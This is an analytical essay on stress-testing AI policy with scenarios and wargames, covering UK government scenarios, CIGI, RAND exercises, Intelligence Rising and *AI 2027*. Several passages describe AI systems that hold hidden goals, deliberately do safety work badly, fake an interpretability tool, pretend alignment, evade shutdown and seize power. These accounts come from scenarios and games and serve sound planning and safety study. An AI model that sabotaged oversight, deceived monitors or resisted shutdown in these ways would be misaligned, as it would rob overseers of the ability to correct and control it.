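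The RAND team drew on this method for its eight scenarios and discussed the assumptions behind each one. For example, the scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads depends on the United States keeping its lead in research and talent, companies and agencies adopting AGI quickly, and allies helping to deny chips to rivals. Being first must also bring a lasting advantage, which the team doubts because a close follower might gain just as much. Developers must also make AGI reliable, which the team described as a significant assumption on which researchers disagree. The team reversed that assumption in the AGI Coup scenario.

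The same steps work for an ordinary policy. Suppose a government plans to tax the profits of AI companies and pay every adult a share. The plan assumes that AI makes the companies more profitable, that they can't move abroad, and that they keep control of their AI systems. If companies can move, the government might do better to tax land, which can't be moved and which Korinek expects to rise in value as the economy grows. A scenario about companies leaving could change the choice of tax. If no one controls the AI systems, neither tax is likely to raise money. A scenario in which control fails would confirm that the plan depends on control, but it would not help the government choose between the taxes.

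Now suppose the government also wants AI to run the payments. If the government lost control of that system for a month, millions of people would be paid only if it had kept enough staff and records to pay them another way. This test should include a temporary failure of control, because the government would prepare differently if it took that possibility seriously.

The method is limited to assumptions that planners notice. The designers of the B-36 bomber would have struggled to write down "nobody will have jet fighters" as an assumption, because they had not yet considered that anyone might. AI control is now a familiar subject, so planners have less excuse for leaving it off their list of assumptions.

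### When policy changes the outcome

Whether control holds in a scenario depends partly on the policies being tested, even though a designer can fix the outcome in advance. CIGI points out that governments can make AI more controllable through research funding, standards, transparency rules and legal liability. They could also create the plateau themselves by agreeing to forbid AGI until they had adequate assurance that it was controllable and secure. The RAND team had a similar problem with its axes, because export controls on chips affect how many actors can build AGI.

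Ignoring this can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a government must choose between a fast AI programme and a cautious one that spends several more years on safety. Suppose also that early success scores 100, late success scores 90, and loss of control scores 0.

| Programme | Control holds | Control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 90 | 0 |

An option that does at least as well as the alternatives in every scenario is certain to be a right choice only if choosing it does not change which scenario happens. The fast programme does better than the cautious one in the table's first column and equally well in the second, but the cautious programme is meant to make failure less likely, and the table leaves out that effect.

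A better test starts with something the government cannot change, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, and works out the result from that and the policy together. CIGI notes that some experts think a lesser intelligence may never be able to control a vastly superior one, so the test should include the case where control is impossible. It should also include a policy of not building superintelligence, which scores 40 here because people still get some of the benefits from less capable AI.

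| Policy | Control is easy | Control is hard | Control is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| No superintelligence | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Each policy is now best in one column. The numbers are made up, and the government still has to judge how hard control will probably be, but readers can at least see the argument for caution. In a game, the organisers can let the outcome depend on the players' moves and the rules instead of fixing it in advance.

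Planners can also overestimate the influence of policy. The bottom row of the table assumes that a ban works everywhere, and Barnett and Scher likewise assume that countries largely obey a halt when they rate the risk under it as low. In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, the United States and China both sign a treaty to restrict AGI but secretly keep developing it because each suspects the other of cheating. Testing a halt therefore requires one scenario in which countries comply and another in which they cheat.

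## Comparing scenarios with opposite control outcomes

When control holds in some scenarios and fails in others, planners can compare one of each. For example, a health ministry might test a plan to let AI manage hospital waiting lists, and find that it works in a rich, peaceful world with obedient AI but fails in a poor world at war with disobedient AI. The ministry might conclude that loss of control ruined the plan, when the hospitals in the second world had in fact run out of money.

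A *matched pair* is two scenarios that differ in the control outcome and in as little else as possible, just as a drug trial compares treated and untreated groups that are as alike as researchers can make them. If a plan succeeds in one scenario and fails in the other, control is the most likely reason. But a scenario writer decides what happens rather than observing it, as doctors do in a trial, so a matched pair shows what the writer thinks would follow from losing control, in a form that other people can check.

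### How the UK office chose its scenarios

The British scenarios show why a published set may not contain a good pair. In 2023 the Government Office for Science listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five axes: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Crossing the axes gave 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and the office settled on five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

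Both steps make matched pairs less likely. The consistency checks favour outcomes that people expect to occur together. For example, the experts thought safer AI fitted best with international cooperation. If every scenario followed that pattern, nobody could tell whether a policy had worked because AI was safe or because countries were cooperating. The vote then rewarded variety, so two scenarios that differed only in control would have seemed redundant. Variety is a sensible aim for a set that every government department will use, but it makes causes harder to separate.

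For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science split job losses from use, which made six axes, and again published five scenarios. It reworked four from the earlier set and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with more of the opportunities. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
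|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries develop leading AI systems and that most people can get access to them. A high score for displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers instead of helping them. (An annex to the 2026 edition gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, but the scenario itself gives it a 3.)

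AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and AI remains poor at open-ended work and at coming up with original ideas. In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy, few people lose their jobs, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals. Operators occasionally lose control of their systems, and some rogue systems have gathered resources, evaded shutdown and caused service outages.

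In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have pushed developers to make AI safer and allied governments to agree on standards. People remain involved in most tasks, and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and employers replace staff so quickly that unemployment reaches recession levels. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and the resulting drop in spending almost cancels out the growth AI would have brought.

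In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the United States and China are in an arms race. The leading AI has hidden goals and already runs critical systems. It secretly sabotages any work that might limit its autonomy.

### Finding the closest pair

A planner can look for a pair by taking one scenario with a security score of 4 or 5 and another with a score of 1 or 2, then adding up the differences on the other five axes. Augmented Growth and Take-Off differ by 2 points on capability, 1 on distribution, none on adoption, 3 on displacement and 4 on cooperation, a total of 10. There are six possible pairs:

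| Pair | Difference in security | Total difference on the other axes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation Economy and Take-Off | 3 | 5 |
| Slow Burn and Open Frontier | 2 | 7 |
| Augmented Growth and Open Frontier | 3 | 9 |
| Augmented Growth and Take-Off | 4 | 10 |
| Transformation Economy and Open Frontier | 2 | 10 |
| Slow Burn and Take-Off | 3 | 14 |

Transformation Economy is a better comparison for Take-Off than Augmented Growth is. Transformation Economy and Take-Off both have the lowest score for cooperation and heavy job losses, and in both a small number of American organisations control the leading systems. Augmented Growth and Take-Off have the best and worst security, but if an agreement on international inspections works in the first and collapses in the second, the reason may be that governments were already cooperating in Augmented Growth and preparing for war in Take-Off.

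The totals are crude because they weight every axis equally. The 2-point difference in capability between Transformation Economy and Take-Off is the difference between an average person and something better than nearly every expert. This difference affects how well a rule requiring human approval for every important decision works. People in Transformation Economy still sometimes overrule AI, whereas in Take-Off they approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The rule works less well in Take-Off, but reviewers would struggle just as much with an obedient system far cleverer than they are.

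The scenarios also differ in economic growth, which is weak in Transformation Economy but reaches the levels of the post-war boom in Take-Off. A government might therefore find it easier to pay for unemployment benefits in Take-Off, where it has lost control of AI, at least until the AI interferes, but this comparison isn't useful for understanding control.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, so they suit a different kind of test, such as testing a plan for recapturing a moderately capable system that has escaped. But their distribution scores differ by 2 points, and wider distribution is partly responsible for the loss of control, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Comparing them therefore cannot separate the effects of rogue systems from those of wide access. This may not matter to a regulator deciding whether to let companies publish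 their models, since the regulator wants to know the combined effect.

### The missing case

None of the 2026 scenarios combines the highest capability with good security. In the 2023 set, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" did, at least by its scores of 5 for capability and 4 for safety. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" also scored 5 for capability, but only 1 for safety. The two were otherwise a poor match, differing by 4 points on access and 3 on use. The office later merged them into Take-Off.

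Because of the merger, people who use the new set can't distinguish the effects of extremely capable AI from the effects of uncontrolled AI. The Department of Health and Social Care chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off to test its policies, so its only scenario with uncontrolled AI was also the one with the most capable AI.

The missing case may be unlikely. The office notes that safety measures tend to lag behind capability, especially when progress is fast. A planner can still write the case by changing Take-Off.

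In Take-Off, control fails because the leading system picked up its goals during training and its developers did not notice. The smallest change that would reverse this outcome is for training not to produce those goals. The developers would then avoid the failure by luck, since they would still race, ignore warnings and be unable to follow the system's reasoning.

A more ambitious change is to have the developers find and remove the hidden goals. This version is more useful to someone designing a safety policy because it shows what would have to go right. It is also a worse match for the loss-of-control scenario, because the developers would need better tools, time to use them and leaders willing to wait. Leaders would probably wait only if the arms race were less intense, so the two scenarios would differ in international relations as well as control. It makes sense to write the lucky version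 first, to see what losing control does, then the ambitious version, to work out how to prevent it.

Either way, the two scenarios should match until control fails in one of them, and then differ as much as the failure makes them. For example, a system with no hidden goals does not sabotage research that might limit it, so by 2030 people have better ways of overseeing AI. That difference belongs in the pair because control caused it. Forcing both worlds to look the same in 2030 would erase the damage that the comparison is supposed to reveal. The UK scores can help a planner find a promising pair, but because they describe the world in 2030, the planner still has to read how each world got there.

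Malicious use needs separate attention, because the UK security axis includes it. Changing Take-Off's security score from 1 to 5 would remove the criminals along with the disobedient AI. In Take-Off, the leading systems resist attempts to trick them into breaking their rules, but terrorists who obtained the underlying technology could still do great harm. Both facts should stay as they are. The result might read:

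> By 2030 the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive work. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls them. China is close behind, and both countries are rushing to use AI in their armed forces. Developers cannot follow the systems' reasoning and have ignored warnings about possible hidden goals. The systems have no such goals and would accept correction or shutdown. Millions of people have lost their jobs. Terrorists could do great harm if they stole the technology.

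An international limit on military AI would be valuable both in this scenario and in Take-Off, since the arms race could cause a war in either. A law that let officials shut down a disobedient system would be of no use in this scenario, because the systems obey, and in Take-Off the system would try to stop officials from using it.

### War, tyranny and extinction

CIGI's three superintelligence scenarios can be compared at an even higher level of capability. People keep control in Hypercompetition and Hyperpower by using trustworthy AI systems to oversee more capable ones, but they lose control in Rogue ASI.

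Hypercompetition comes in two versions. In one, five private companies each have a superintelligence: two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. In the other, the American and Chinese governments have one each. No owner can be confident of defeating a rival without suffering badly in return. The result might be a stable stand-off, but a miscalculation could start a catastrophic war, especially early on. In Hyperpower, a single owner of superintelligence has no rivals, so the danger is tyranny instead of war.

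In the third scenario, a superintelligence pretends to share its makers' aims. It may give them new medicines or weapons, and it gets people to work for it by hiring, threatening or persuading them. Once it has robot factories that can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people and destroys or disempowers them.

Hyperpower and Rogue ASI are nearly a matched pair, because both can involve a single superintelligence of the same ability. They would look alike for a time, since a rogue system helping its makers defeat their rivals would appear to be under control. The match is imperfect because CIGI gives the rogue scenario a different history, in which reckless developers beat cautious ones.

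CIGI recommends policies for each scenario separately. Comparing the three scenarios shows which policies would help in all of them and which would help in one but do harm in another. The table includes some of CIGI's proposals and some other policies that can be judged using its scenarios.

| Policy | Hypercompetition | Hyperpower | Rogue ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | Might expose plans for an attack | Might expose a plot to seize power | Might expose early signs of hidden goals |
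| Be able to stop anyone from building superintelligence | Prevents the war, but gives up the benefits | Prevents the tyranny, but gives up the benefits | Prevents extinction |
| Keep essential services able to run without computers | Helps after a cyberattack | Helps little | Helps if people have to shut down the internet |
| Merge rival AI projects | Lowers the risk of war | Makes tyranny easier | Removes the pressure to be reckless, but leaves one project that could fail |
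| Help an ally to finish first | Intensifies the race | Replaces a hostile ruler with a friendlier one | Brings the disaster closer |
| Prepare to destroy a dangerous data centre | Could start the war | Might stop a tyrant, or start a war | Might stop a rogue system early |

The first three policies help at least a little in every scenario. The second also has a major downside in the controlled scenarios, since a controlled superintelligence could make everyone rich if its owners allowed it. The last three are harder to judge because they help in some scenarios and do harm in others.

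Merging projects is the clearest case. For Hypercompetition, CIGI suggests that AI companies prepare for possible alliances, but it also says that a merger of the rival companies would turn the scenario into Hyperpower. A government that merged projects to escape a war would need strong checks on whoever ran the merged project. Conversely, breaking up a monopoly makes tyranny harder but puts superintelligence in more hands, and if superintelligence can't be controlled, each extra project adds another chance of disaster.

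The case for helping an ally build superintelligence first depends almost entirely on control, because the winner's values matter only if the winner can control it. At the Ottawa workshop, participants discussed American and Chinese versions of the Hyperpower scenario separately. Several thought that shared values would make an American superintelligence less threatening to Canada. Some called a Chinese one "the worst thing that could possibly happen", even though the set of scenarios included human extinction.

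Attacking a data centre is risky for a similar reason. CIGI suggests governments prepare to isolate or destroy the data centre that houses a rogue superintelligence, and to shut down large parts of the internet if it escapes. In Hypercompetition, the same attack on a rival's obedient system would be an act of war. Participants who discussed the American version of Hyperpower thought the main risk was nuclear conflict, which a frightened adversary might start before the gap in power grew too large. CIGI wants countries to coordinate their emergency plans in advance, which would help because an attack both sides had agreed to would be less likely to provoke retaliation.

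CIGI argues that governments should probably start now on policies that help in most scenarios and on those that matter in only one, because the cost is modest compared with the stakes. This is good advice for whistleblower protection and backup systems, which can be pursued together, but it doesn't help a government choose between merging AI companies and breaking them up.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

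*AI 2027*, published in 2025, comes closer to a matched pair because its two endings share one history. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 its latest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and has developed goals of its own. When OpenBrain asks it to help make the next system safe, Agent-4 deliberately does some of the work badly. To hide this, it also does badly on other tasks it expects researchers to use for comparison, but it guesses wrong about which ones they will use, and they become suspicious.

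A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, with some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then builds a fake tool for reading an AI system's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Eventually the AI systems kill almost everyone.

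In the "slowdown" ending, the company investigates Agent-4 and replaces it with Safer-1, which it builds from an older model. Safer-1 reasons in words that its developers can monitor, whereas Agent-4 could think in a form that people could not read. For large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out. The company builds more capable systems on similar principles, and people stay in control.

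The endings branch from the same moment, so earlier events can't explain why they differ. That is a big advantage over the UK set, where each scenario has its own history. But besides changing the pace of work and the design of the AI, the slowdown ending has other American companies hand over their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the story's writers, explain that this works because the companies' leaders cooperate by accepting token payments, not suing, and joining the merged company. In the story, the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and the project can readily combine about 50%. The slowdown ending doesn't show what would happen to a real government that slowed down while its companies fought it in court.

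The more important question is whether people survive in the slowdown ending because the committee chose well or because the technical problem turned out to be solvable. As with the fast and cautious programmes, the answer depends on how hard AI is to control:

| Decision | Quick repairs are enough | Slower, careful work is needed and succeeds | Nothing works in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Control holds | Control fails (race ending) | Control fails |
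| Slow down | Control holds, but benefits arrive later | Control holds (slowdown ending) | Control fails later, unless people stop altogether |

Both endings of *AI 2027* belong in the middle column, the only one in which the committee's decision determines whether people keep control. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of that decision only if the problem is too hard for quick repairs but easy enough for a careful team to solve. If the problem is easier than that, slowing down causes delay without changing the outcome, and if it is harder, slowing down gives people time that they would have to use to stop.

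The writers' notes suggest that the outcome in the middle column was not an obvious one. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. They also think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 scheming, in which case the committee would have had no evidence to discuss and neither ending would have happened. Even after catching it, the researchers in the slowdown ending use Agent-4 to help build Safer-1 because people can no longer keep up with the research unaided. The researchers believe they can control Agent-4 while it helps. If they are wrong, it might sabotage its replacement, and the slowdown would fail.

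Luck could also make the race ending less deadly, since Kokotajlo and Lifland find it quite plausible that a system like Agent-4 would care about people's welfare to some extent. A planner testing a proposal for slowing down could add two short endings, one in which the committee slows down and control still fails, and one in which it carries on and nothing terrible happens. If the proposal still looked sensible across all four endings, its appeal would depend less on how the writers had arranged the story.

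The slowdown ending gives the committee the power to decide what future generations will be like, which AI systems gain in the race ending, so it should not be treated as simply the good one either. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company executive who wants to act before the president orders the AI systems to be loyal to him, and a president who thinks it absurd that an unelected executive should control them. Each has a reason to move first. CIGI's Hyperpower scenario has the same danger, so a policy for slowing down AI also needs to be tested on whether anyone could remove or overrule the committee.

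### Giving every scenario two endings

Planners can apply the same device to a whole set of scenarios by giving each one an ending in which control holds and another in which it fails. For the UK scenarios, this would produce five pairs, and the two versions in each pair would share the same history and level of AI capability up to the fork. Planners could then compare the pairs to see how the effect of losing control changes as AI improves. In Slow Burn, a system that escaped might disrupt some services for a few weeks before engineers contained it. In Take-Off, it might never be contained. A government could use this comparison to see at what level of capability its emergency plans would no longer be enough.

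The point where the two scenarios diverge needs a date and a single cause. The writer should list every later difference between the endings and say whether the change in control produced it. If the uncontrolled ending includes a financial crash that would have happened anyway, the crash should appear in both. It also helps to have a second person look for luck that occurs in only one ending, such as a rival country that waits in one and attacks in the other for no stated reason.

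People in a one-day workshop will probably not get through all ten endings. If the policy concerns only one kind of AI, one pair of endings at that AI's level of capability is enough. For example, a hospital regulator worried about the next three years could fork Slow Burn and leave the superintelligence scenarios to the defence ministry.

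## Games in which control is decided during play

The writer of a scenario decides whether people keep control of AI, but in a game the outcome depends partly on the participants, who act as presidents, company executives and sometimes the AI itself. *AI 2027* had to specify whether its fictional committee would slow AI development, whereas the organisers of a game can give real people that choice and observe what they do. But the players cannot decide whether a fictional AI would obey them. To settle that, the organisers can ask an umpire, roll dice, have someone play the AI, or fix the answer in advance and hide it from the players.

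### An umpire's ruling

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, grew out of an exercise that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early games, which had few rules. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. A facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with the help of a random number. The story in one game ended in 2035, with the facilitator inventing both the reports that someone had built AGI and the range of confidence in its safety, from 25% to 75%.

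An umpire can respond to a plan that the rules don't cover, such as an offer to pay a rival to keep its AI off the internet. When a plan fails, though, players can't easily tell whether the plan was bad or the umpire just expected AI to be hard to control. Avin and his colleagues partly dealt with this by holding a discussion after each game, in which the facilitator revealed any hidden facts and the players recorded which rulings they disputed. Larger wargames sometimes use a separate group of umpires, which helps only if the umpires don't all share the same view of AI.

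### Rolling dice for safety

Intelligence Rising later gained more rules. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A game usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. A game takes four or five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

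Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing what the others have chosen. Policy actions range from treaties to naval blockades, and teams can act in secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together, using each team's scores for military power, cyber power, political influence and money.

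Teams advance through four levels of AI by doing research. The highest is *radically transformative AI*, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches this level can deploy its system, and then rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds. Several teams often deploy on the final turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system makes the game end badly for everyone.

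Players learn from this rule that they have to put resources into safety before they need it, and that even careful teams can be unlucky. The facilitators typically roll the dice even when every team has kept to an agreement to wait for strong evidence of safety. The rule is less realistic about what people would know afterwards, because the dice immediately show everyone the result, while a real system with hidden goals might appear safe for years.

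### How the rules set the failure rate

It is tempting to count how many games end in disaster and treat the result as an estimate of the risk. A simplified game shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that control has a 10% chance of failing in each turn, whatever the players do, and that the game ends if it fails. The chance of getting through one turn is 0.9, so the chance of getting through four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The other 34% of games end badly. The designer can change that figure by choosing a different risk or a longer game:

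| Chance of failure per turn | Games of four turns that end badly | Games of eight turns that end badly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |

Someone who ran 43 of these games could expect about 8 disasters with the mildest settings and 36 with the harshest. Neither number would be evidence about real AI, because both follow from the designer's rules.

Rolling separately for each team has a similar effect. If each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the risk of disaster is 10% when one team deploys and 27% when three do. The race looks more dangerous partly because the rule treats each system's faults as independent. If two teams had copied the same flawed design, which is plausible in a game with so much spying, it would make more sense to roll once for both.

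Organisers can learn more by counting decisions. For example, they might count how many groups give up a turn of research to halve the risk. That number depends on the players, but also on what the rules reward.

### What happened in 43 games

In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator explicitly offered teams that were about to deploy radically transformative AI the option to delay. The most striking result, reported by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, is that no team ever chose to delay because of imminent safety concerns. Ignorance is not a good explanation, because many of the players knew a lot about AI risk and at least 39 of the games included people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

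The game itself may be part of the explanation. Teams have formal conditions for winning, and a team that waits on the last turn may never get another chance. After an afternoon of play, players may also want to see how the dice land, and they don't face the consequences a real company would. Some groups did agree to pause earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and their games often ended better. This suggests that a pause is easier to arrange before any team is close to winning, although the games also ended better partly because a rule rewards safety research.

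The facilitators saw other incentives to race. Players representing companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their research into more capable AI and hurried to catch up on safety just before deployment. Teams stole one another's research in game after game. In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

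Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put effort into inspections. A government that plans to rely on a treaty could use this part of the game to find out which promises its own officials would be tempted to break.

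Some other patterns are less informative because the designers built them in. Governments usually reacted too late to new AI systems, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. China nationalised its AI companies more easily, but an American team that tried this had to pass extra tests representing opposition in Congress or the courts. The Chinese government also tended to behave more responsibly than the American one. Since most players were American or European, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, this mainly shows how Westerners interested in AI imagine China.

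The evidence also depends heavily on memory, because the three facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also helped to design the game and co-wrote the paper about it. Each listed recurring patterns separately before a fourth author, who had not run any of the games, helped them combine the lists. This was sensible, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers.

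Most of the patterns are described with words such as "often" rather than counts, and people remember a game that ended in nuclear war more easily than one that ended quietly. The report that no team delayed deployment is less vulnerable to this bias, because a facilitator would probably have remembered an exception.

### A player as the AI

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which one participant plays the AI. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes his taking that role in a group of about a dozen. Others played the American president and his chief of staff, and one person represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, during which the AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

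Adler began by rolling dice to determine what the AI valued. The AI was not malicious, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. The players' actions in this exercise help determine whether the AI gets what it wants.

An opponent who is trying to win can expose weaknesses that a dice roll would miss. In one run, the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits. The companies tested it mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway, so they never discovered its ambitions. In another, an AI with good goals kept announcing that it was holding back its abilities, and the alarmed humans assumed it was hostile. A planner testing a monitoring policy could learn from both mistakes.

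In one run, a cautious American government led an international pause and people kept control easily, but in another, where China was the cautious country, the AIs won easily. The Chinese players had less computing power and fewer allies to bargain with, and the story started only about nine months before superintelligence. That is a plausible reason to think American leadership matters, but two runs with different starting positions can't show how much.

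A human player is also a poor substitute for a superintelligence. Adler points out that a real one would probably think of better plans than his. The exercise could therefore make control look too easy, but it could also make it look too hard if the organisers let the AI persuade people more easily than a real system could.

Agreement between the exercise that Adler joined and *AI 2027* is weak evidence for either. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and Adler's game took its rate of AI progress from the story. If a game ends much as the story did, that may be partly because they share the same assumptions.

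### A crisis of unknown origin

The last approach is to settle the control outcome before the game and let the players discover it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior officials on the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond.

The exercise opens with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

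| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act quickly to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. Waiting for an answer was difficult because the possibility of further attacks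 made them favour more aggressive action.

In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what they want. Participants in every run wanted to strike back. They considered options from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, but they did not know what would work. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then.

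The discussions exposed gaps in the government's powers and plans. Officials had no good way to shut down selected machines, many of which belonged to private companies or came from abroad. They had no back channel to China for discussing a rogue AI and no rules of engagement for fighting one. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise a response. In the two runs where participants discussed how to address the public, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

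A government can start to fill these gaps without knowing how likely a rogue AI is, but it should first check that the gaps are real. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the same run. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and other organisations, who may have known less about what agencies could already do.

The exercise may also make a rogue AI too easy to identify. Participants in a series called "Day After AGI" will probably suspect AI sooner than officials would in a real crisis, and real investigators might not have a confirmed answer within a week.

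RAND could test how much this matters by writing three versions of the second turn, one for each suspect, and choosing one at random after the players had committed to a response. RAND has run hundreds of AI crisis simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, so it should be able to find enough groups. Some players would prepare for war with China and then learn that an AI was responsible, while others would share sensitive information with China and then learn that China had launched the attack. The organisers could see which early decisions the players could still reverse.

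## Testing a policy against a set of scenarios

The players in RAND's exercise had to invent a response on the spot. More often, a government department already has a policy and wants to find out where it would fail. It can do this with a policy stress test, which needs no dice or umpire. The Government Office for Science allows two hours and up to 16 people for the test, but warns that one workshop gives only rough results, so a complex policy may need several.

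In the office's version, each group takes one scenario, imagines living in that world, and decides whether each policy is robust, redundant or in need of modification. The facilitator puts the verdicts in a table, with policies down the side and scenarios across the top. These labels have no place for a policy that does damage, which is a serious omission when the subject is AI control. If control holds in some scenarios and fails in others, planners can use four groups instead:

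- *Robust*: the policy does acceptably well whether or not control holds.
- *Useful only if control holds*: it achieves little in the uncontrolled scenarios but does no great harm there.
- *Useful only if control fails*: it is a wasted expense in the controlled scenarios.
- *Harmful in one case*: it helps in one kind of scenario and makes the other worse.

A government may accept some wasted expense, as people do when they buy insurance, but it needs to redesign a harmful policy or decide which risk to run.

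### Writing down the aim and the assumptions

Before the groups meet, somebody has to write down what the policy should achieve and how to tell whether it has. Otherwise a group can call almost any result a success. If a government wants AI agents to handle benefit claims, the aim might be to cut the wait from six weeks to one without making more wrong decisions.

Success is harder to define for a policy on AI control itself, because a year without a disaster is little evidence that the policy works. Convergence Analysis suggests judging such policies by a *theory of victory*, a term from military planning. The theory combines an *endgame*, a lasting state in which AI poses a negligible risk to humanity's survival and future, with a plausible strategy for reaching it. The strategy has to specify what people should do, so hoping for a lucky technical obstacle doesn't count. The endgame also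 has to leave people free to choose their long-term future, so a dictatorship wouldn't qualify even if it were perfectly safe.

It is very important that the endgame lasts, because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If a policy holds the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Convergence Analysis therefore wants the yearly risk to keep falling, though it accepts that a less durable policy may be worth having if it gives time to develop a better one.

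Convergence Analysis discusses three theories. Under a moratorium, countries agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold indefinitely. Under an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or an agency that uses AI has the power to keep everyone else's AI safe. Under defensive acceleration, governments and companies develop protective uses of AI faster than harmful ones. Convergence Analysis does not choose among them, and when none is clearly best, it prefers measures that support several, such as strengthening the organisations that govern AI.

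An official testing a plan for benefit claims doesn't need a theory of how humanity survives, but should add a second measure of success: whether the plan leaves people better or worse able to direct, correct and stop AI. Larger plans may need more than two measures. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues treat war and the concentration of power as severe risks alongside an AI takeover, and a Leviathan might prevent the takeover while concentrating power completely.

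The planner then lists what the policy relies on, as in assumption-based planning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, did this for five US proposals on governing AI, according to BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, part of an online course. CSET examined each proposal's assumptions about who would oversee it, who would take part and whether the mechanism would work. An international limit on AI training, for instance, needs inspectors, the participation of the United States and China, and a way to see what computer chips are doing. No US agency can yet verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy.

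New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet tells officials to ask what might "break" the policy. It also warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that supports what one already believes. People who have spent a year on a policy are likely to miss some of its weaknesses, so someone from another team should write the first draft of the list.

### The British guidance

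With its 2026 scenarios, the Government Office for Science gives officials six prompts:

- *Ask* how the team would meet its objectives in this world, and what would become easier or harder.
- *Plan* how the team would know that events were moving towards this future.
- *Test* the team's plan in each scenario, note where it fails, and look for changes that would help in several.
- *Consider* which scenario is best for the UK or for the team's objective, and how the team could help to bring it about.
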